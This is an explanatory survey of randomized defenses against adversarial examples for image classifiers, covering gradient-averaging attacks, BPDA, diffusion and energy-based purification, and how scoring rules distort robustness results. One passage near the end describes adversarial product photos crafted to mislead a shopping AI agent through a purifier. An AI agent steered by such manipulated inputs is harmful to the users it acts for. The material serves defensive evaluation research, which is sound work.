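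Most of the attacks in Dhillon and colleagues' published paper took one gradient step, with the gradient averaged over 100 random draws, but one test used many steps with ten draws each. Athalye and colleagues were therefore not quite fair in criticizing the paper for testing the defense with only a single step. When each color value could change by at most 4 levels, the iterative attack left 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network left only 50.8%, so an attacker did better by ignoring the defense than by attacking it. Dhillon and colleagues explained that attacks on a random network are noisier and require more computation. This is probably true, but it also means that the 76.7% reflected the weakness of the attack.

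Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws per step and reported 0% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), Guneet Dhillon, who helped develop the defense, and Nicholas Carlini, who helped develop the attack, reported that the attackers' copy of the defense had a flaw that weakened it. The ten-draw attack failed against a correct copy, but a new attack using BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

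The defense was eventually broken, but averaging ten draws had not been enough. The slopes of the pruning step may have been a bigger obstacle than its randomness. One of Dhillon and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. They found that adding plain random noise to the weights and to the layers' outputs gave no protection, and they left the difference as an open question.

### Ordinary PGD is often enough

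In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that attacks on randomized defenses usually succeed even without averaging over random draws. They first tested a defense that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. PGD fooled the network on every picture, both with ten steps that each averaged over five random rotations and with fifty steps that each used only one.

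They then took the code from earlier attacks on five published defenses, turned off the averaging, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The table covers three of the five defenses.

| Defense | Gradients per picture, with averaging | Attack success | Gradients per picture, one draw per step | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
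| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Stochastic Activation Pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Success rates against the other two were 98.4% and 96.1%. The pruning result is weak evidence because it reuses the attack code from 2018 and probably has the same flaw, but the other results do not depend on it.

The earlier example shows why this works. Suppose the attacker can compute 100 gradients. With ten steps of ten draws each, 74% of the steps go the right way. With a hundred smaller steps of one draw each, only 58% do. In both cases, the color value ends up on the right side of its starting point about nine times in ten. The wrong steps cancel out over the course of the attack, so PGD averages over the draws without needing to be modified.

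Xie and colleagues fixed the patterns before starting their attacks, so the errors in the gradients were the same at every step and could not cancel. If the defense had drawn a new pattern at each step, a few hundred steps of PGD would probably have broken it.

Averaging gradients over several random draws at each step does help when the draws disagree strongly. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range of a color value, and allowed the attack 1,000 gradients per picture. A hundred steps with ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a thousand steps with one draw each. They concluded that most published defenses had too little randomness to stop even a standard attack, and an obvious response is to add more.

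### Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak defenses into one, known as BaRT. It applies a random selection of transformations, such as JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and color changes, in random order and with random settings. With 25 transformations available, there are about 12 trillion ways to apply ten in sequence, even before counting the settings. The comparison with opinion polls applies here too, so the large number of sequences is a problem for an attacker only if different sequences produce conflicting gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, suggests instead that such numbers make it very hard for an attacker to prepare.

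Raff and colleagues knew about obfuscated gradients and tested BaRT with EOT and BPDA together. They claimed up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work. A summary from NVIDIA gives BaRT's accuracy under attack as 57.1%, where an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT because its developers could not release their code. They attacked it with a perturbation limit of 16/255 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks in this table all used PGD with EOT and differed only in the source of their gradients.

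| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| That of imitation networks, for most transformations | 52.3% |
| That of the identity function | 36.5% |
| The exact one where it exists, otherwise that of imitation networks | 25.2% |

In the original evaluation, Raff and colleagues trained a small network to mimic each transformation and used its gradient in place of the real one, even when the transformation was already differentiable. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network cannot mimic a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel picture much farther. Errors also build up when several of these networks are chained together. Even the identity function, used in place of these networks, gave the attacker better gradients. The later evaluation of Sabre also mistakenly replaced a gradient that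 worked.

A better choice of transformations might still have resisted attack, so Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version of the defense with 33 differentiable transformations. They used an automatic search to find its most robust settings.

| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
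| Their own attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

An evaluator using standard EOT would have credited this defense with 70.8% accuracy under attack on Imagenette. The EOT identity guarantees that the gradient estimate is right on average but does not limit its noise. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the noise in three ways. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses, but they averaged the logits and then took the difference between the largest wrong logit and the correct one. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcuts between layers. Finally, they used momentum, so each step followed a running average of earlier gradients as well as the latest one. Momentum without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%.

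In the example with a single color value, halving the standard deviation would raise the accuracy of ten averaged draws from 74% to 90%, the same gain as using four times as many draws. The improved attack still took more than a thousand steps before the defense's accuracy leveled off.

AutoAttack did worst of all because it usually stops working on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. That is sensible against a fixed network, but a randomized network may misclassify an image by chance and may well classify it correctly on the next random draw.

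BaRT kept about 30% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar figure, 29%, and counts BaRT among the few defenses that remain robust to attacks designed for them. An undefended network scores 0%, so the randomness may help. But the 30% is an upper bound, because the attack struggles to converge, and adversarial training without any randomness gave 45.3% in the same study. Combining BaRT with adversarial training gave 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and only 8.7% on Imagenette, where adversarial training alone gave 37.1%.

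### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined randomness with a new way of pooling predictions, an idea taken partly from the small, constant movements of the human eye. The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color.

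The network also makes predictions from its intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers mostly still classify it as a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores so that an attacker can't succeed just by making one layer extremely confident. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. In the released code, each class's final score is the third-highest of its resulting scores.

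They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both under AutoAttack at 8/255 and without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the network produced changes that people could recognize as features of the new class, and they hypothesized that a network with this property would also be robust.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* tested networks trained with the released code, whose starting figures are slightly lower. From the fourth row on, each attack adds to the one above it.

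| Attack, within 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack, then testing the resulting images on the full defense. CrossMax isn't random, but it masks gradients because each class's third-highest score comes from one layer at a time, and that layer changes as the attack proceeds. Adding EOT then removed only about five points. That figure understates the effect of averaging, because the final row also used up to 100 draws per step.

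These figures come from 100 pictures and are uncertain by a few percentage points. They correct an earlier version of the re-test, in which a bug let the attack change pictures by ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. The testers now save the adversarial pictures and check them with a separate program. Some of these pictures do show recognizable changes, such as a cat taking on features of a dog, so a network can have this property and still misclassify nearly nine in ten pictures under attack.

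### Robustness against invariance

Strong random transformations also confuse the network they are meant to protect. Designers usually deal with this by training the network on transformed pictures, and Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defense. A classifier F is invariant to a random transformation t if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every picture x and every draw of t

If training makes a network fully invariant to a random input transformation, the defended classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one, so any adversarial example for one also fools the other. Training that brings the network closer to invariance therefore reduces the protection the transformation can give.

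They prove a version of this for a very simple task. Each example is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and around −1 for the other. The undefended classifier goes by the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by up to ε. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Training then teaches the classifier to subtract 1 again, and finally the defense takes a majority vote over many draws. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these values:

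| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the random number helps at first but the gain disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy. The more common measure, the share of all examples that stay correct under attack, never improves. The randomness caused extra errors, many of them on examples that an attacker could have flipped anyway. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of real defenses to errors that the defense itself introduces.

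The proof by Gao and colleagues is a limited guide to real networks, because in their task the undefended rule is already the best possible one against the attacker, so no defense could have improved on 69.1%. An undefended image network scores 0%, so it has much room to improve, and averaging over random changes might remove some of its mistakes. Averaging over bell-curve noise does support mathematical guarantees of robustness, and Gao and colleagues make an exception for it.

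The definition of invariance also covers every picture, including adversarial ones, but training teaches the network to ignore the transformation only on ordinary photographs. The network might still react to the transformation on adversarial pictures, and a defense could exploit that difference. Gao and colleagues recommend that future designers look for this kind of randomness.

Their experiments suggest that existing defenses mostly don't have it. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images and limited the attack's perturbations to 8/255. After the network was trained on transformed images, its clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The pattern was weaker with Gaussian noise. At noise levels of 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen label almost never worked before training and worked much more often afterward, though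 the defense kept some of its effect. The 30% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 also fits poorly with a complete loss of protection, since their defense averaged its predictions over many draws. The trade-off is a theorem only for the simple task, though it seems to be a strong tendency in real networks.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness does hinder a black-box attacker, who can estimate the slope of the score in one direction by sending two slightly different pictures and comparing their scores. Suppose the difference between the pictures changes the score by 0.01, while the defense's randomness varies it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker would have to send each picture about 800 times to reduce the uncertainty in the comparison to half the effect. That is about 1,600 queries for one slope, where a fixed network would need two. An attacker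 with white-box access gets all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 picture from one gradient computation.

Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations hinder attackers with few queries. In a companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found no evidence that such defenses work against white-box attackers.

The same effect can mislead an evaluator. Evaluators often use gradient-free attacks, like the one in AutoAttack, to check whether a defense only hides its gradients. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites randomization as the most common reason these attacks fail. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their Imagenette defense and counted even a single misclassification as a success, the gradient-free attack was the least effective, lowering accuracy only from 78.0% to 77.3%. Their own attack lowered the same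 defense's accuracy to 6.3%.

Attackers can also get around the protection against queries. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to work out which transformations a system uses by observing its answers, then average over them on a local copy without querying the system. To prevent this, the defender would have to keep changing the set of transformations. An attacker can also skip the estimation and send images computed on a different network. In the test of Stochastic Activation Pruning, examples from the undefended network were more effective than the direct attack.

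## Purification with diffusion and energy-based models

A purification defense runs a long, randomized computation on the input before classifying it. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, cleans the input, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The generative model has learned only from ordinary photographs, so it should keep the pictured object and remove the attacker's changes. One purifier can protect many classifiers without retraining any of them, and unlike adversarial training, it doesn't require its designers to choose an attack to train against.

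These defenses have misled evaluators in two ways. First, the attacker's gradient has to pass through every purification step, and many tests approximated that gradient poorly. Second, each run can give a different answer, so the same adversarial image may count as a success or a failure depending on how many times the tester runs the defense and how they combine the results.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

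In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested two early purifiers that searched for a realistic picture close to the input. PixelDefend adjusted the input within a small limit to make it more probable under a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Defense-GAN used a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. Defense-GAN ran gradient descent to find the z whose picture G(z) came closest to the input, then passed G(z) to the classifier.

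An attacker who differentiates through such a search multiplies the slopes of all its steps. Over 100 steps, a slope of 0.9 per step gives a product of about 0.00003 (a vanishing gradient), and a slope of 1.1 gives about 14,000 (an exploding gradient). PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it would still work if the gradient shrank evenly. But a real search shrinks the gradient far more in some directions than in others, and rounding errors can be larger than what is left.

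Reparameterization avoids the search altogether. The attacker writes the picture as h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged, so that

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

and then looks for a z that fools the classifier f. For Defense-GAN the obvious choice of h is the generator itself, since a picture that G produced is already its own closest match. Athalye and colleagues did find adversarial digits among the generator's pictures, so even a perfect search would not have saved the defense. The actual search was imperfect and altered those pictures, so they fell back on BPDA, which broke the defense only partly. They also used BPDA to break PixelDefend.

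### How DiffPure works

Later purifiers used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. To train one, researchers add noise to photographs and teach the network to take it out again. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defense called DiffPure. It starts by adding noise to the input x:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

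Here ε is drawn at random from a bell curve, separately for each color value, and α sets how much of the picture remains. For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of a little over 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker changes each value by at most 8 levels, which is small compared with the noise.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps. At each step, the network estimates how to make the picture slightly more like a photograph, and the defense applies that change and adds a little new noise. The classifier receives only the final picture.

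Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise is added, but too much noise also erases the features that identify an image's subject. The noise level is therefore a compromise, and the proof does not establish that the difference left at the chosen level is too small for an attacker to use.

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack at 8/255 with gradients averaged over 20 random draws (EOT). The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data reached 65.24% robust accuracy. A version of their defense that adds no further noise while denoising reached only 39.86%, and they suggested that it was easier to attack because it had much less randomness.

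### Four ways to get a gradient

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, stores every intermediate value from the forward run and then works backward through them. Each denoising step calls a network with tens of layers, so the whole computation has thousands of layers, as Kang, Song and Li pointed out in *DiffAttack* (2023). Storing the intermediate values for all of them soon uses up a graphics processor's memory.

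Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which needs very little memory. It treats denoising as a continuous path and solves a second equation backward along it, recomputing the intermediate images together with the gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) showed how much this can matter with SODEF, a non-diffusion defense whose designers had also relied on the adjoint method. The classifier alone kept 53.69% accuracy under attack. With SODEF added, it kept 57.76% when the attacker used adjoint gradients but 49.28% when the attacker used ordinary backpropagation, so the defense had made the classifier slightly less robust.

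Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process for attacking diffusion models. It removes the same amount of noise in 10 large steps instead of 100 small ones, so it fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients on this short process and tests the resulting pictures on the full one.

BPDA is cheaper still, because its backward pass treats the purifier as the identity function.

The remaining method, checkpointing, gives exact gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, run the purifier forward and save only the picture after each step and the random noise that went into it. They then go backward one step at a time. For each step they load the saved picture, redo the step with the same noise, and apply the chain rule:

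∂L/∂x_t = (∂x_(t−1)/∂x_t)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x_(t−1)

Here x_t is the picture with t steps still to go, and L is the classifier's loss. After computing the gradient for x_t, the method discards that step's intermediate values and moves to the step before it. A hundred saved CIFAR-10 pictures take up little more than a megabyte. The running time roughly doubles because every step runs twice. Du and colleagues checked that the gradients match those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

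### Why BPDA fails here

A purifier is designed to remove small changes to its input, so its slope is far from 1 in most directions. The identity function has a slope of 1 in every direction, so it is a poor stand-in for the purifier's slope, even though a purified picture looks much like the input.

Suppose a classifier reacts five times as strongly to fine speckle as to a broad shift in color, and the purifier removes 99% of the speckle but only 20% of the color shift. After purification, the speckle has an effect of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 and the color shift an effect of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. BPDA ignores the purifier's gradient, so it assigns them effects of 5 and 1. The attack then uses its allowed perturbation on speckle, which the purifier almost entirely removes.

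Du and colleagues ran PGD with both kinds of gradient on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of three purifiers with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 runs.

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion model with discrete time steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

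In 2018, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) was the way to attack defenses that looked robust because their gradients were broken. Against DiffPure, however, a BPDA attack left accuracy at 86%, while an attack using exact gradients reduced it to about 42%. A tester who relied on BPDA would therefore have measured roughly twice the robustness found with exact gradients.

Many designers of purifiers relied on BPDA, and according to Lee and Kim, most considered it the strongest white-box attack available because it didn't need the purifier's own gradients. When Lee and Kim replaced it with the surrogate process, the accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that uses the original picture to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. The accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero when they computed its gradients directly.

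### DiffPure from 70.64% to 42.75%

The following tests all attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same classifier architecture. They used different samples of 256 to 512 images, so differences of two or three points between their results mean little.

| Year | Gradient | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| 2023 | Adjoint method | PGD | 74.38% |
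| 2023 | Surrogate process | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| 2023 | Surrogate process | PGD | 46.84% |
| 2023 | Adjoint method, with extra losses | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| 2024 | Exact | AutoAttack, 10 steps | 48.05% |
| 2026 | Exact | AutoAttack's version of PGD, 100 steps | 42.75% |

Most of the fall in measured robust accuracy came in 2023, when Lee and Kim replaced adjoint gradients with surrogate gradients and AutoAttack with PGD. Neither change would have been enough alone. PGD with adjoint gradients did no better than the original test, and AutoAttack with surrogate gradients still left robust accuracy at 63.60%. AutoAttack had also done poorly against the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

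Kang and colleagues reached almost the same figure with a different method. They wanted a signal that did not have to travel through the whole computation, so they added a second loss at many of the intermediate steps. The attacker uses this loss to push each partly denoised picture away from the equally noisy picture produced while noise was being added. They also introduced a form of checkpointing to this problem, but according to Du and colleagues, Kang's attack on DiffPure still used the adjoint method.

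Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, doubted that such additions were necessary. They argued that an ordinary attack with correct gradients already steers the denoising network, which can be fooled like any other network, into producing a picture of the wrong class. Their theorem to this effect mostly restates the fact that the gradient passes through the denoiser. Their experiments are better evidence. With corrected gradients, the ordinary attack and DiffAttack both left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy on a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, with each label decided by a vote over ten runs. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, DiffAttack did worse, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% for the ordinary attack.

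Those corrections mattered because exact gradients are easy to get wrong. An earlier attack by Yiming Liu and colleagues also used checkpointing and left DiffPure with 62.11% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05% with only 10 attack steps, though they averaged each gradient over 128 draws. They traced one likely fault to rounding. A widely used diffusion program stores the current time in one number format, but the code that redoes the steps may use another. If it does, the times stop matching, and the attacker differentiates steps that the purifier never took. In a test on one picture at DiffPure's usual setting, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient.

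Kassis and colleagues found another fault in DiffHammer, a 2024 attack by Kaibo Wang and colleagues. DiffHammer assumes that only some purification runs are vulnerable and that gradients from the others mislead the attacker. Wang and colleagues reported that it cut accuracy on the larger classifier to 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for an ordinary attack, counting a picture as broken if any of ten runs failed. But their code saved the pictures from a run with small steps and then computed gradients as if the steps had been twice as long. After this was corrected, accuracy fell to 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to chance, which seems too hasty for a difference of 18 pictures out of 256. The gap shrank to three pictures, though, when each picture's label was decided by a vote across the ten runs.

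The worst failure they found involved a purifier called MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the picture toward it at each step. This guidance is itself a gradient, and standard software does not differentiate through a gradient unless told to. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. When the attack did differentiate through the guidance, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 runs, and to 2.73% when one wrong run among the 128 counted as a failure.

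The 2026 figure of 42.75% comes from Du and colleagues, who used 100 attack steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws. They also reran the surrogate attack on their own pictures, and it left 50.59%. Exact gradients therefore improved the attack by about eight points over a good approximation, much less than the surrogate process had improved on the adjoint method. They also take 18 minutes per picture instead of 4, so an evaluator with little computing power would do well to start with the surrogate process.

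DiffPure had seemed to beat the best comparable adversarially trained network by about five percentage points, but now trails it by more than 20. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy with one standard classifier fell from a reported 40.93% to 22%, though Du and colleagues tested only 100 images. The drop was smaller under the l2 limit of 0.5, where the exact attack left accuracy at 70.00% on a single run, compared with 78.58% in the original paper. DiffAttack had already reported a lower figure of 64.06%.

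The new figures also cast doubt on the explanation of why DiffPure's less random version was weak. That version kept 39.86% accuracy under attack in 2022, and the full version now keeps about the same. The attacks and images differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but much of the extra randomness's apparent benefit may have come from hindering the attack.

### Energy-based purification

An energy-based model is a network that assigns each picture a single number U, its energy, which is low for realistic pictures and high for others. To purify a picture, the defense repeatedly moves it toward lower energy and adds a little noise:

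x_(k+1) = x_k − (η²/2) · ∇U(x_k) + η · z_k

Here η is the step size and z_k is a fresh random draw. The defense that Du and colleagues attacked takes 1,500 such steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory somewhere past 150 steps, so earlier tests used BPDA, and the defense's designers reported 54.90% accuracy from those tests.

Each step already contains a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. The slope of one step is

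I − (η²/2) · H(x_k)

where I is the identity and H is the table of second derivatives of U. The original model used a simple function made of two straight lines between its layers. A straight line has no curvature, so H is zero almost everywhere, the slope of every step is the identity, and so is the product of all 1,500. The exact gradient of this purifier is therefore the same as BPDA's.

This is an unusual case of gradient masking, because the gradient is correct but computing it exactly does not help the attacker. The energy function still curves on a larger scale, as a many-sided polygon approximates a circle, but the curvature is at the corners, where the derivative does not capture it. The k-Winners-Take-All networks had a similar problem, because their gradients were accurate only over a tiny range.

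Du and colleagues trained a new, smooth model with otherwise the same structure. Its second derivatives are no longer zero, so exact gradients differ from BPDA's. Attacks using BPDA left the new model with 49.80% accuracy, close to the original model's 53.50% under BPDA, while attacks using exact gradients left it with 6.08%.

The 6.08% figure was measured on the retrained, smooth model, not the original. The two models have the same design and respond similarly to BPDA, so the original is probably about as weak. Running the adversarial images that fool the smooth model through the original would test this directly. Du and colleagues leave models with unsmoothed functions to future work.

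### Three ways to score a random defense

Once the attack has produced a picture, the tester still has to decide whether it worked. Published tests use three rules:

- **One run.** Purify the picture once and see whether the classifier gets it right.
- **Average of many runs.** Purify it many times, average the classifier's outputs, and see whether the combined answer is right. A majority vote is a close relative of this rule.
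- **Any failure in many runs.** Purify it many times and count the attack as successful if even one answer is wrong.

If the defended classifier gets a picture wrong in 30% of runs, the picture has a 70% chance of counting as robust under the first rule. It almost certainly counts as robust under the second rule, and almost certainly does not under the third rule with ten runs. If the classifier gets the picture wrong in 70% of runs, averaging lowers the picture's chance of counting as robust from 30% to almost zero.

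Averaging can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy. It raises accuracy when an attack leaves many pictures just on the correct side of the decision boundary, and lowers it when most have crossed over. Du and colleagues saw both effects in their tests. Averaging 50 runs instead of using one lowered DiffPure's accuracy under their own attack from 45.69% to 42.75%, but raised it from 55.49% to 61.57% under DiffAttack, which they reran.

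The DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%, so the rescored figure is almost 15 points higher. Averaging accounts for only about six of those points, since the rerun already gave 55.49% on a single run. The rest may come from using different images or from when the tester counts an attack as successful. Du and colleagues warn against counting a success as soon as the defense fails on one random run during the attack, because that failure may be a lucky draw that doesn't repeat. They save the adversarial images and test them afterward with fresh noise. For the energy-based defense, rescoring an image this way takes 27 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

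Robust accuracy is much lower under the third rule. On the larger classifier, Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% when ten runs were combined by vote and 17.19% when a failure in any of the ten counted as a failure.

They call the one-run rule statistically invalid, which is too strong. A single run is weak evidence about any one picture, but over a large enough sample it gives a fair estimate of how often one attempt succeeds. Many samples, however, are small. When Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 pictures, the one-run scores were 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaged over 50 runs, the scores were 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

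The right rule depends on the system. DiffPure purifies each picture once, so the one-run rule describes an attacker who gets a single attempt. If the attacker can resubmit the same picture, as a spammer can, the third rule fits better. The averaging rule describes a defender who purifies every picture 50 times, so a defender who purifies once should not report a score obtained that way.

Voting gave some protection within the 8/255 limit, so Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that replaced this limit with a cap on visible difference, as measured by a network that approximates human judgment. The attack spreads each change smoothly over neighboring pixels, because DiffPure's noise drowns out fine patterns but leaves broad ones. It cut DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% even when 128 runs voted. This counts against the broader claim that purification protects against unanticipated attacks,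 which was one of the main arguments for it, though it does not refute claims about robustness within the 8/255 limit.

### Claims of robustness in 2026

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, claim far higher numbers than any of these. Their purifier adjusts the picture repeatedly instead of running a diffusion model from noise to photograph once. At each round it denoises the current picture at a high and a low noise level. The high-noise estimate, u_c, has lost most of the attack but also fine detail, and the low-noise estimate, u_f, has kept more of both. The purifier then moves the picture toward

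u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

where γ sets how much detail to put back. A variant uses three noise levels, and another adds a model of what adversarial changes look like, trained on examples of them.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wesego and Rooshenas report 88.57% accuracy under PGD for the three-level version, with 93.45% on clean images. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28%. But their attack took only 20 steps and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier, the kind of shortcut that had inflated DiffPure's measured robustness.

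They also ran AutoAttack through the full computation on 128 images. The basic two-level version's accuracy fell from 88.27% under the approximate attack to 71.09%. For the version with the added model of adversarial changes, accuracy did not fall and was 87.50%. That is the strongest result in its favor, but AutoAttack is a weak test of a random defense. Against DiffPure, AutoAttack had left accuracy 17 points higher than PGD with the same surrogate gradients. PGD with exact gradients through the full purifier, scored on fresh runs, would be a much harder test.

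Another result from Wesego and Rooshenas suggests that the l-infinity figure of 88.27% is too high. Approximate PGD with an l2 limit of 0.5 left the basic version with only 69.21%. Accuracy is usually higher under l2 than under l-infinity, as it was for DiffPure in the same comparison (82.11% and 51.25%). Wesego and Rooshenas describe l2 changes as smoother and more spread out, and an evenly spread one moves each value by only about 2/255. Many of the pictures that fooled the purifier under l2 therefore probably also lie within the l-infinity limit of 8/255, and the l-infinity attack missed any that do. Adding a term that makes the two denoised estimates agree raised the l2 figure to 88.99%, again under the approximate attack.

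The purifier's designers did some checks for gradient masking. Their purifier treats its target as fixed during each update, which could block gradients, but removing that feature lowered the three-level version's accuracy only from 88.57% to 87.13%. They also tested the version with the added model on 64 images, using the smooth, low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*. It kept 90.10% accuracy, while a DiffPure-style purifier fell to zero. The designers ran all these tests themselves, and DiffPure's designers had also tested their purifier with what they believed were full gradients.

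Researchers are also starting to use purifiers to protect AI agents that read web pages, not only classifiers. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several purifiers in front of an agent that picks one of five products in a simulated shop. The attacker may change the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, enough for a person to notice. With one diffusion purifier, accuracy was 87.5% against an attacker who did not know about the purifier and 57.5% against one who optimized the photo through it. With a version that adds more noise, accuracy fell less, from 89.2% to 80.8%. Lin and colleagues describe the lower figures as upper bounds. Their attack averaged only two random draws per step, while Kassis and colleagues had found that gradients through DiffPure kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws.

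## What randomness itself contributes

Better attacks removed most of the accuracy reported for random defenses, but some defenses still keep a little, such as the 30% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The remaining accuracy may reflect real protection, or the noise may still be hindering the attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) advises designers to avoid randomness wherever possible if the attacker has white-box access, because a deterministic version of the same defense does about as well without giving persistent attackers an extra opportunity. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier reached a milder conclusion, that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason for it.

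### Trying the same picture again

Suppose a random defense labels a certain picture correctly with probability p each time it runs. An attacker who needs only one mistake can keep sending the same picture. If the runs are independent, the probability that all N attempts fail is

p^N

A picture with a probability p = 0.8 of surviving each attempt has an 11% chance of surviving ten, and one with p = 0.99 has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. The attacker needs no gradients and sees only the label. Lucas and colleagues call this effect of repeated attempts the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

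A deterministic copy of the defense draws its noise once and reuses it for every prediction. It gets about 80% of the pictures with p = 0.8 right, and its accuracy on them is still about 80% after a thousand attempts because resending a picture doesn't change the prediction. Lucas and colleagues state the comparison slightly too strongly, as if it held for every picture. On the other 20%, the deterministic copy always fails, while the random defense has an 11% chance of withstanding ten attempts. Averaged over many pictures, though, the deterministic copy can't do worse than the random defense.

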